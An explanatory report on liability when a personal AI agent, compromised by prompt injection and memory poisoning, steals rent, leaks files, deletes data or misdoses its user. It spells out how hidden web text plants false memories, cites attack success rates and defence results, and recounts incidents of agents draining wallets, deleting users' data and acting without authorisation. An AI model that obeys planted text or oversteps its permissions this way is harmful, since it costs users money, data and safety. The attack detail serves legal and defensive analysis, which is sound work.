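# Who bears liability when a compromised personal agent harms its user

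## The parties, the losses and the legal terms

A personal agent is an AI assistant that keeps a memory of one user across sessions and can act on that user's accounts and files. It can make payments, buy things, send messages and delete documents. A compromised agent is one that acts on instructions or information planted by an attacker, while its software otherwise runs as designed. When a compromised agent harms its own user, contract law, the law of accidents, payment rules and consumer statutes can all affect who bears the loss. These rules differ between the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom.

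Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The page contains text that a human reader cannot see, and the agent treats it as an instruction. This attack is called prompt injection. The instruction makes the agent store a false record in its memory that the landlord has a new bank account, which security researchers call memory poisoning. The user gets an ordinary summary and notices nothing. When the rent is due three weeks later, the agent, which the user has told to pay it each month, retrieves the stored account number and sends $2,400 to a thief. The landlord has received nothing, so the user still owes the rent.

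Other planted beliefs lead to other losses:

| Variant | Planted belief | What the agent does | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | The landlord has a new bank account | Pays $2,400 to a thief | Stolen money |
| Tax file | A stranger's address belongs to the user's accountant | Emails the user's tax file to the stranger | Leaked data |
| Photo archive | The archive is a spare copy | Deletes the user's only photo archive | Destroyed data |
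| Medicine dose | The safe dose is higher than it really is | Gives the wrong dose, and the user is injured | Bodily injury |

The differences matter because courts do not treat all losses alike. Bodily injury gets the most protection nearly everywhere. Stolen money is easy to count but, as explained below, often hard to recover from anyone except the thief. A photo archive may matter greatly to its owner but have no market value, and a user whose tax file leaks may lose no money for years, if ever.

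Incidents similar to some of these have already happened. In May 2026 an attacker sent a Morse code prompt over X to Grok, a chatbot, and Bankrbot, a bot that carries out cryptocurrency transactions. The bots then transferred 3 billion tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. Another entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), concerns an agent that deleted users' emails and hard drive data with no attacker involved. A separate flaw in the same agent let malicious websites take control of it. *Agentic Browser Security*, by Chaikin and Sahib, describes prompt injection through web pages in Comet, Perplexity's AI browser.

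Computer scientists have started to define this class of harm formally. *Owner-Harm* (2026) defines an agent as harming its owner when the world is worth less to the owner after the agent acts than before, and at least one of the agent's actions caused the change. In the paper's "indirect" form, an adversary manipulates the agent into the harmful actions, and all four variants fit this form. The paper also defines the owner as the party that "bears accountability for agent actions", but whether the owner should bear it is the legal question in dispute.

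### Who could pay

The loss starts with the user and stays there unless some legal rule moves it. The candidates are:

- the attacker, who wrote the hidden text and took the money;
- the user, who clicked on the page, gave the agent access to the bank account and perhaps ignored a warning;
- the vendor, which supplies the agent and decides what it may store and when it must ask for confirmation;
- the model developer, which trained the AI model on which the agent runs, and which may or may not be the vendor;
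- the maker of an add-on, meaning third-party software that gives the agent a further ability;
- the website that carried the text, possibly in a comment or advertisement that its operator never read;
- a merchant, if the agent bought something;
- the bank or other payment company that carried out the transfer;
- an insurer that has agreed to cover the user, the vendor or the bank.

Several parties may share liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* includes the cloud provider that hosts the model among them, and notes that open models complicate matters because a business can build an agent on a model that another company trained and a third hosts. The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reported that American experts usually see the company that created the agent as the most obvious target of a civil suit. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University,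 told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that companies that host and deploy the models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

The creator is a less obvious target when the weakness came from someone else's software. Krebs on Security (2026) described an attack on the coding assistant Cline. In January 2026 an attacker opened a report on Cline's public code page, and its title contained an instruction to install a particular package. The attacker then exploited other weaknesses to get the malicious package into an official update. A user who lost files after installing that update could blame the attacker, Cline, or the supplier of the tool that read the title, and the companies could blame each other.

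Insurers pay only what they have agreed to cover, and they must set the price of that coverage in advance. There is still no settled way to price the risk of AI agents, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*.

### Why the attacker seldom pays

The attacker is clearly liable. Tricking an agent into sending away $2,400 is a crime in all three jurisdictions, and the victim can also sue for the money.

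Collecting damages from the attacker is difficult. The user first has to work out, three weeks and perhaps several hundred pages later, which page carried the hidden text, and then who put it there. The receiving account may be in the name of someone who lent it out for a fee. The money may have moved on within hours, possibly to a country whose courts will not help. The lawyer's bill would pass $2,400 long before the search ended. After the Grok theft, the X account linked to the suspected attacker disappeared, and AMBCrypto's *AI-linked wallet drained via prompt injection in Bankr exploit* called this a common pattern.

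Courts can act against a prompt injection when they know who planted it. A plaintiff in Connecticut hid prompt injections in court filings, hoping to sway any AI system that reviewed them. The court sanctioned the plaintiff although it does not use AI, according to the OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026). But litigants have to file under a name, while a thief who plants an injection on a web page can stay anonymous. In practice, the dispute is therefore among the parties whom the user can find and who have money.

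### The legal terms

A contract is an agreement that courts will enforce between the people who made it. The user has one with the vendor (the terms of service), one with the bank and one with the landlord, but usually has none with the website or with a model developer that is separate from the vendor. A contract can create a claim, for instance if the vendor promised a certain level of security. It can also reduce a claim through a liability cap, which limits what the vendor must pay however much the user lost. Companies further up the supply chain also make contracts with each other about who pays. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II*, a law firm's analysis of US law, notes that these contracts do not bind consumers.

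A tort is a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract, such as causing a car crash. Users rely on tort claims to sue parties they have no contract with, though they can often bring these claims against the vendor as well.

Negligence, the most common tort, means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care that one owed to the injured person. To succeed in the rent example, the user would have to show that the vendor owed a duty of care, that a reasonable vendor would have done more (such as making the agent ask before paying an unfamiliar account), that this omission caused the loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss.

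Under strict liability, the user need not prove that anyone was careless. The most relevant form here is liability for defective products. If the agent counts as a product, the user need only prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the harm. American courts often consider reasonableness when deciding whether a design is defective, however, so the distinction from negligence is less clear in practice. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) describes another form, which makes those who engage in abnormally dangerous activities (unusual and highly risky ones) pay for foreseeable harm even if they took reasonable care. It also describes the rule that employers are liable for torts their employees commit in the course of their work, and says courts could plausibly extend this rule to AI agents acting for their designers or users.

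Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the developers of AI systems that hacked outside companies to the owner of a tiger in an unlocked cage: "you are responsible for not putting a lock on that cage" (quoted in Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). That is an argument from negligence, because the fault lies in the missing lock. The traditional common-law rule for wild animals is strict liability, which makes owners liable for the injuries their animals cause, however good the lock. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts, as the law now stands, would probably not hold AI makers strictly liable so long as judges regard the technology as beneficial to society. If Calo is right, most American users harmed by an agent would have to show that its maker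 failed to take a reasonable precaution.

Pure economic loss is lost money that does not follow from bodily injury or damage to property. The stolen rent is a textbook case. Courts in the United States and England are reluctant to award such losses in tort, partly because one careless act can cost many people money, and partly because they expect people to protect their finances by contract. The injured user in the medicine variant does not face this obstacle and can claim lost wages as well as damages for the injury. Whether the user who lost the photo archive faces it depends on whether a court regards digital files as property.

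Attribution is the legal rule that treats an agent's act as the act of its user. It comes from the law of agency, which deals with people who act on behalf of others, called principals. For example, if a company's buyer signs an order within the limits of the job, the company has to pay. If attribution applied to the rent, the law would treat the user as having made the payment, which would weaken any claim that the bank should refund it. Even if bound by the payment, the user could still have a good claim against the vendor whose product misdirected it.

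### Why the agent cannot be the defendant

Human agents can be sued for their own wrongs because they have legal personality, the capacity to own property, owe debts and take part in a lawsuit. Companies have it too, but AI systems do not under current American law, as PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains, drawing on an analysis by the firm Gamma Law. Even if an agent controls the user's bank account for months, it owns none of the money, so a judgment against it would be worth nothing.

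Companies have had little success blaming the software either. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, an airline told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity", responsible for its own wrong statements about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the argument and held the airline liable. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whose essay the Casualty Actuarial Society cites, explain that AI agents generally have no intentions of their own, so the law looks to the people or companies behind them, as principals.

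Since January 1, 2026, California's statute AB 316 has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This gives the user only limited help. In the rent case, the vendor would more likely blame the thief than the agent's autonomy, and AB 316 does not bar that defence. The user must also still establish negligence, a defect or some other ground for the claim.

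### The state of the law in December 2026

The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit calls the question of who answers for an AI agent's actions "unsettled" in the United States. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market debut that customers and users could bring claims over rogue agents under an uncertain legal framework, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026). The prospectus left open whether an agent's actions count as a product, a service or something else, and when they bind the person who deployed it, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Flags 'Significant & Unpredictable' Legal Risk From Autonomous AI Agents*. The answers largely decide whether strict product liability applies and whether the agent's actions are attributed to that person. A prospectus has reason to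 list every conceivable risk, but *Agents of Chaos* (2026), an independent collection of case studies of AI agents, also notes the absence of established doctrine for their failures.

Regulators have not filled this gap. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, dismissed the idea of agents that "break loose" on their own and suggested that liability would fall on the developers or users who instruct them. Ferguson also asked whether an innocent user should answer for an unforeseen result, the Free Press Journal reported, but he left the question open. The user in the rent example is in that position. In the European Union a new product liability directive takes effect in December 2026, and courts have not yet had time to interpret it. Axios reports that the directive will make it easier to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software.

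No court appears to have decided this exact question. Four web and news searches found no lawsuit, filed or decided, in which a user sued over a compromised agent. The searches did not cover court databases, so an unreported case may exist, and private settlements and arbitrations would leave little public record.

The nearest decided case comes from China and involved no attacker. In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about university admissions. The app described a campus that did not exist, insisted that the details were right, and promised 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) if they proved wrong. The user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG writes that the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026, and that the judgment is final because neither side appealed. Sixth Tone reported that the court classified the AI's output as a service rather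 than a product, so the user had to prove both fault and actual harm. The court also refused to treat the promise as the developer's own, because an AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights", as quoted in City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000*. The ruling binds no court in America or Europe, but it shows that the choice between product and service can greatly affect a user's claim, and a vendor outside China could borrow its reasoning.

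Two American lawsuits are similar, but neither involves a compromised agent that harmed its user. In *Craddock v. OpenAI*, filed in federal court in California on July 7, 2026, a business owner alleges that ChatGPT drafted faulty confidentiality agreements and gave a false sense of legal protection, according to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*. The plaintiff is a user, but nobody tampered with the AI. California's suit against OpenAI, the subject of PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026), concerns agents that attacked another company.

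Losses can occur without leading to court cases, because few people would hire a lawyer over $2,400, and a vendor that fears a bad precedent has good reason to refund a user who complains loudly enough. After an incident with an agent from the coding company Replit, the company's chief executive publicly promised the affected user a refund, but *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) notes that the refund depended only on the executive's goodwill.

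## How a false belief is planted, and what defences achieve

The rent goes to the thief only if the agent reads the page, stores the false account number, retrieves it and sends the payment. Different parties control these steps, and some steps leave much better records than others.

### From web page to payment

When the user asks for a summary, the agent reads the whole page, including the hidden text. Anthropic has written that every web page, embedded document and advertisement its browser agent encounters could carry malicious instructions. The website's operator could have removed the text if it arrived in a comment or an advertisement, and the vendor could have scanned the page before the model processed it. The user could have avoided the page but had no reason to. The browsing history may later show that the agent visited the page, but the attacker can change or delete the text in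 the meantime.

The agent then has to save the false account number. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which text gets into an agent's long-term memory:

- The text contains an explicit instruction to remember something, and the agent obeys it.
- The vendor's standing instructions tell the agent to save whatever seems important, and the model judges that the text qualifies.
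- The agent condenses a long conversation into notes when it runs out of room, and the planted text ends up in the notes.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, and a planted step becomes part of it.

Once the model decides to save the entry, typically nothing checks it before it is saved. Only the vendor can add such a check. The entry records what the agent came to believe, but Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where an entry came from.

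Agents retrieve memories in different ways. OpenClaw, one of the two personal agents that Dash and colleagues tested, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. The other, Hermes, loads its stored memory into every new session. Many systems fetch the entries closest in meaning to the user's request, so a false entry about the landlord's bank details is likely to be retrieved when the user asks the agent to pay the rent. The vendor could hold back entries that came from strangers. If the vendor keeps a log of retrieved entries, it would connect the payment to the false memory.

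Finally the agent sends the $2,400. The vendor could have made it ask the user first, the user could have compared the account number with an old statement, and the bank could have questioned a payment to a new recipient. This step leaves the clearest record, with an amount, a time and an account number, but it shows only an ordinary payment by the user's own agent, with no trace of the web page.

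### Why the model obeys the page, and why delay helps the attacker

A language model receives the vendor's instructions, the user's request and the text of the web page as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Dash and colleagues explain that nothing in the sequence's structure separates commands from material that the model should merely read. Developers can train a model to give less weight to commands that appear in web pages. This training has a strong effect, but well-chosen wording can still overcome it.

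Storing a stranger's text in memory makes the problem worse. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that agents often insert stored memories into the system prompt, the block of standing instructions at the start of a session, which models learn to trust highly. When they do, the stranger's text sits among the vendor's instructions, and defences that inspect incoming pages and emails no longer apply to it.

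Das and colleagues also measured how long a planted memory keeps working. They sent an email assistant a single malicious message, which told it to forward the user's words to the attacker whenever the user discussed a sensitive subject such as tax or health. The assistant went through 100 ordinary sessions before the user raised such a subject. The attack still succeeded in 80 to 100% of trials with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the type of memory, and in 15 to 85% with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The researchers had refined the message automatically against a copy of the system, so these figures apply to a well-prepared attacker. The scenario closely resembles the tax file variant.

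By then the original page or email is no longer in the model's working text. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, describes how writing such content into memory turns a one-time attack into a lasting failure of provenance, the record of where information came from. When the landlord complains, the cause could be anything the agent has read.

### A test of the whole chain

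*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied "sleeper memory poisoning", in which a planted memory lies dormant until a later conversation. Each of its 700 test cases paired a document, such as a news article, a court decision or a piece of code, with a false statement about the user. In 500 cases the statement was meant to change how the assistant talked, for example by inventing an opinion or preference. In the other 200 it was meant to change what an agent did, for example by making it leave a liability clause out of job offer letters. The attacker controlled only the document and could not see the user's memory, the vendor's instructions or the later conversation. The attack used one reusable wording for all the cases.

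When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored the false statement in 99.8% of the conversational cases and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. In the cases about actions, which are closer to the rent example, the rates were 91.5% and 81%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it much less often, in 64.2% of the conversational cases and 6.5% of the cases about actions. Rates fell for all six models when a separate program decided what to remember.

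The researchers then removed the document and opened new sessions. On agent tasks related to the planted memory, the system retrieved it 94 to 98% of the time. Once the memory was retrieved, the agent did what the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of evaluations. On unrelated tasks, that figure was 6 to 17%.

The 60 to 89% figure therefore applies only once the attack has passed two earlier stages. Across all stages, with a separate program handling memory, the attack succeeded in 3 to 66% of related agent tasks and in no more than 5% of unrelated ones. Most of the variation comes from the storing stage, because the models differ far less in what they do with a false memory once they have it. A request to pay the rent is closely related to a memory about the landlord's account, so the rent example belongs to the higher-risk group.

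The study has several limits. Another AI model judged the outcomes, although it agreed with human judges on 97.5% of the agent cases. The researchers had to reconstruct some vendors' instructions from leaks or by inference. They used one malicious document per session, and they did not test whether users would catch the problem by reviewing, correcting or deleting memories. They also tried attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. On each site, 24 of 25 attacks planted the memory. Because the researchers chose attacks that had already succeeded, these results confirm that the method works on real products but not how often it works. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released models that resist injection better.

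### Real attempts and real losses

Businesses already try to plant memories in their customers' assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported on the "Summarize with AI" buttons that many websites now display. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. In the cases Microsoft collected, the prompt contained both a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. The researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in fields including health, finance and legal services. Free tools make such buttons easy to add to a website.

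All 31 were legitimate businesses, according to Microsoft, so if one of these prompts harmed a user, the attacker would be an identifiable business. Microsoft did not measure how many attempts worked. It said that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several behaviours reported earlier in its own Copilot. The harms it described, such as a small business losing its reserves on a cryptocurrency platform, were hypothetical.

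Das and colleagues recount that security researchers have also planted lasting memories in ChatGPT and Gemini. These were demonstrations, and most surfaced only briefly before the companies fixed the flaw. The theft from the Grok-linked wallet was a real loss, but the published account describes an immediate transfer and no stored memory. Neither Microsoft nor the academic studies document a user who lost money through a poisoned memory. Such a loss would be hard to recognise, because the victim would see only a mistaken payment or a bad recommendation.

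### How often injection still works

The attack success rates that vendors report have fallen quickly. When Anthropic tested its Chrome agent without added protections in August 2025, 23.6% of attacks succeeded, according to Willison (2025). A year later, instructions hidden in outside material succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models an average of 2.94 to 3.77% of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the newer model resisted 99.79% of such attacks, so about 0.2% succeeded. No attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder.

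Attackers are more likely to succeed when they can try repeatedly. According to VentureBeat's report on a February 2026 Anthropic system card, a single attempt against an agent operating a computer screen succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The security company Gray Swan gave attackers 15 attempts per scenario and estimated that they would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a Gray Swan test of Opus 5, the rate was 2.0%.

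The published tests closest to a personal agent are OpenAI's tests of dots, the always-on agents it runs on Astra. An automated attacker sent dots 16,600 malicious emails mixed in with ordinary ones, trying to extract private information or divert payments, and none succeeded. Another 2,638 attempts, in which the attacker refined its emails after each failure, also failed. Human testers found weaknesses, mainly in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked for approval, and OpenAI tightened its rules in response. OpenAI says the remaining known attacks need considerable preparation, along with very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques. As described, the tests looked for unauthorised actions but did not plant a false belief and check whether the agent acted on it weeks later.

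These rates come from deliberately hostile tests, so they do not measure an ordinary user's chance of being attacked. Even a small rate still matters to a vendor. If a million users each met one attack of the kind OpenAI tested, a success rate of 0.21% would mean about 2,100 compromised agents. A vendor that builds on a different model may face far higher rates. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, stored the false memory in 88.5% of Pulipaka and colleagues' action cases.

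The companies do not promise to stop every attack either. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes even a 1% success rate for a persistent attacker as a meaningful risk.

### What the defences achieve

Filters scan incoming material for signs of an attack. Dash and colleagues tested four of them against memory poisoning. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. It uses a large language model, so each scan requires extra computation. The worst, DataFilter, caught 23% of attacks and flagged more than half of the harmless texts. Filters work best on attacks that contain an obvious command. PromptArmor caught 84.44% of these but only 42.50% of attacks that looked like ordinary information. A notice that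 the landlord has changed banks would belong to the second group. Retraining the filters on memory attacks did not solve the problem.

A vendor can also mark outside material as untrusted and instruct the model not to form memories from it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that this cut the share of false statements GPT-5.5 stored in conversational cases from 99.8% to 4.6%. GPT-5.4 still stored 69.6%, and 84.0% once the attacker had adapted to the markers. Optimised instructions without markers worked better on GPT-5.4, but on Kimi-K2.6 an attacker who adapted to them raised the storage rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. These instructions reduced usefulness little, since the models still saved memories when users asked them to.

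Stricter designs limit what the agent may store or do, whatever the model decides. Das and colleagues measured how well such designs protected their email assistant and how much they impaired its ordinary work. The table gives their results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a memory that stores past conversations in pieces and fetches the most relevant ones. The third column shows average success across seven kinds of ordinary task.

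| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary tasks completed | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | Nothing |
| Store only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | The agent forgets plans and suggestions it made earlier |
| Store nothing from sessions that read outside material | 5% | 71% | The agent does not remember contact details and other facts from emails |
| Cut stored entries to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Longer memories lose their meaning |
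| Label entries by source and block sending after contact with untrusted material | 0% | 71% | The agent cannot read an email and then reply without help |

The source labels in the last row are the only defence here that comes with a mathematical proof. The proof assumes that a label follows the information wherever it goes, but an agent may summarise a web page and save the summary without the label. *Ground Truth First* (2026) cites work by Louck in which attacks got past labels in this way, but their success rate fell to 0% when the system bound each label permanently to the entry's origin. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES, which uses the related principle of controlling where information can flow.

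If a labelling rule had covered payments, the agent could not have sent the rent until the user approved it. The agent would also have to stop when the real landlord emails new bank details, which is inconvenient, but most people would want to check then anyway. The rule would do less against the buttons that Microsoft found, because their text arrives in the user's own input box, and a system that trusts whatever the user enters would probably trust that text too.

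Removing a capability altogether is the bluntest limit on permissions. With memory switched off, attacks on the same assistant succeeded 5% of the time, but it completed only 18% of the tasks, since six of the seven kinds of task depend on memory. A ban on payments would protect the rent just as surely, but it would also remove the feature the user wanted.

Confirmation leaves the feature in place and asks the user to approve each important step. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and no attacker. Confirmation rules reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The test did not measure how often real users approve a request without reading it. A user who wants to pay the rent will say yes to "Pay $2,400 rent to your landlord?" The question helps only if it also shows that the account number is new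 and where the agent got it, so confirmation works best together with source labels.

None of these studies reports what a defence costs in money. OpenAI mentions a "significant compute cost" for a separate system that monitors Astra's tool use for misbehaviour, but gives no figure.

### The facts the law will ask about

Vendors would struggle to call these attacks unforeseeable. In August 2025 Anthropic warned that prompt injection could make an AI "delete files, steal data, or make financial transactions" (quoted by Willison), which covers three of the four variants. The medicine variant has had less attention, although several of the prompts in Microsoft's collection promoted health sites. Vendors are also getting better at finding specific weaknesses before release. OpenAI's automated tester broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers did so in 13%.

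It is harder to say whether a better design was available, and whether its absence makes the product defective or the vendor careless is a separate legal question. Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes on the same underlying model, using planted false facts that contained no command. OpenClaw stored them in 8.33% of cases and Hermes in 64.50%. The difference therefore came from how each product handled memory, which its maker chose. A user of Hermes could cite OpenClaw as proof that a safer design existed. The maker could answer that remembering more helps an agent with long tasks, a point Dash and colleagues accept. The figures from Das and colleagues also support both sides, because the best defence in their tests depended on whether the user mainly wanted the agent to recall facts or to handle email.

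The user had little chance to notice the planting. Agents tend to tell users what they have done, which can expose a change to memory, but *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) showed that an attacker can word an email so that the agent stores a false memory without mentioning it. The paper also assumes that users do not routinely inspect what their agents have stored. Microsoft advises users to check their saved memories and delete anything suspicious, and most assistants have a settings page for this. But some agents keep memories in a database that is not designed for people to read. Even on a readable list, an entry with the landlord's new account number would look like something the user had asked the agent to remember. The user's best chance to notice comes at payment, if the agent shows the account number and says that it has changed. An agent that pays without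 asking removes that chance, although some users will have chosen that setting themselves.

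## Whether the user must honour the agent's purchases and payments

An agent that pays without asking can make a transaction its user wants to reverse. If an honest shop has shipped goods, whether the user must pay depends on whether the user made a contract. If the money went to a thief, the user owes the thief nothing, and the dispute is with the bank that sent it. These contract and payment rules don't help with a leaked tax file, a deleted photo archive or a wrong medicine dose, because those losses involve no purchase or payment.

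### Purchases under American law

Suppose an attacker plants a memory in the agent that the user wants a particular $600 air purifier, and the agent orders one from an honest shop. Nobody at the shop knows about the planted memory.

The starting point in the United States is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer. Under the act, two computer programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did, a passage quoted in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, the trade group of American retail banks. The act's drafters regarded such a program as its user's tool and counted its actions as the user's own. One of their examples is a computer that sends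 a purchase order when stock runs low. The user therefore cannot refuse to pay for the air purifier merely because software chose it.

Attribution settles only whose order it was. The drafters allowed that person to prove fraud, forgery or another reason the order should have no effect, and they expected businesses to use security procedures to answer claims that a hacker had intervened. The user would say that a hacker did intervene. The shop would reply that the user's own agent, properly logged in, placed the order and that nobody tampered with the order in transit.

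UETA also lets an individual cancel an order made by mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, if that agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return the goods and not have benefited from them. The Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error* is one enacted version. The drafters had in mind a person who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's website, and they limited the right to human mistakes, leaving most software errors to the general law of mistake. The right therefore doesn't seem to cover the air purifier case, where the software that went wrong is on the buyer's side and the human did nothing.

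The general law of mistake protects the user less. If only the buyer was mistaken, they can usually cancel the contract only if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The honest shop would therefore probably keep its sale. But if the seller planted the memory, as the businesses in Microsoft's study tried to do, and won the order that way, it would have caused the mistake, and the user would have a good argument for cancelling.

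If the agent is treated as a tool, the user might have to pay for whatever it orders, which can leave them worse off than an employer with a human assistant. An employer has to honour an assistant's purchase only if the assistant had actual authority to make it, or if the employer gave the seller reason to believe so (apparent authority). A human assistant also owes the employer loyalty and care. The Consumer Bankers Association points out that the standard American definition of agency assumes an agent who can agree to take on the role, so it is unclear whether software owes these duties.

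Legal scholars do not agree that agency law should fill this gap. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying it directly to AI agents and uses it as a guide to the harms that designers should prevent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a verifiable record of what the user has authorised, which reduces the need to rely on apparent authority. A shop that checked such a record could refuse to sell a car to an agent with permission only to buy groceries. The record would not prevent the air purifier order if the user had given the agent general permission to shop for the home.

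### International model rules

In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can enact. Under Article 7, the parties to a contract can agree how to attribute the actions of an automated system. Without such an agreement, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The guide that UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law lists factors for identifying this person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. Control may point partly to the vendor, but the other two factors usually point to the user. Under the guide, the user keeps any claim they may have against the vendor.

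But under Article 8, which countries may leave out, the shop cannot rely on the agent's order if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. According to UNCITRAL, the article covers unexpected results caused by third-party interference, which would include memory poisoning.

Both conditions have to hold for the user to avoid paying. The user could probably show that an unrequested air purifier was unexpected, although the shop might point to the vendor's published warnings about prompt injection. But the user would fail the second condition, because the shop received an ordinary order for one air purifier and had no reason to doubt it. The user would therefore have to pay. The user might not have to pay for 400 air purifiers ordered to a small flat, because the shop would have reason to doubt that order.

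The European Law Institute, an independent non-profit organisation that drafts proposals for European law, went further in its model rules on "digital assistants" for consumers. It adopted the 25 articles in April 2025, according to its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Under Article 22, the assistant's actions are not attributed to the consumer when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations. *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025) presents this as a safeguard for cases of "malfunction or overreach" and does not make it depend on what the trader knew. On that test the user could probably refuse the air purifier, and the shop would bear the cost of shipping it and taking it back.

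Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, questioned at the webinar whether this is fair to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably. Tang also suggested that some of the liability provisions might discourage innovation by burdening suppliers too heavily. Dirk Staudenmayer, a head of unit in the European Commission's justice department, cautioned that some provisions may go too far.

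Participants also discussed the opposing argument, that the agent's supplier is best placed to avoid the risk. The shop sees only an order, while the supplier controls the agent's memory and its rules for confirmation. Article 6 of the model rules accordingly requires suppliers to let consumers confirm or object to transactions, or opt out entirely. Another chapter covers suppliers' liability to third parties, which could give a shop a claim against the supplier when an order is cancelled.

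The argument is persuasive for memory poisoning, but weaker if the user turned confirmation off. A claim against a bankrupt vendor is also worth little to the shop.

Model rules bind nobody until a legislature enacts them or a contract adopts them. The European Law Institute (ELI) is also working with UNCITRAL on standard contract terms that businesses could use without new legislation. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants* gives the project's scheduled dates as December 2025 to November 2026.

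Consumers in the EU and the UK can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. Whether an agent's purchase binds the user therefore matters there mainly for purchases outside the cancellation right, such as airline tickets, hotel bookings and goods made to order. US federal law gives no general right to cancel online purchases, so American buyers depend on the shop's returns policy.

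### Bank payments in the United States

A right to cancel does not help when a thief has taken the money, so the user in the rent example needs the bank to restore the $2,400. Whether an American bank must do so depends mainly on Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and covers most electronic payments from consumer accounts, including payments through person-to-person apps. Wire transfers fall under state law instead. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the customer generally bears the loss on a wire transfer if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith.

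Regulation E limits the consumer's loss only if the transfer was unauthorised. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes the regulation together with official comments on its meaning. Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorised if it meets three conditions:

- A person other than the consumer initiated it.
- That person had no actual authority to initiate it.
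- The consumer received no benefit from it.

However, the transfer does not count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the access device to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person's transfers were no longer authorised. An access device is a card, code or other means by which a consumer can start a transfer, so a bank login that the user has stored with the agent would probably qualify. Under official comment 2(m)-2, a consumer is "fully liable" for the transfers if they give an access device and authority to someone, "such as a family member or co-worker", who then exceeds that authority.

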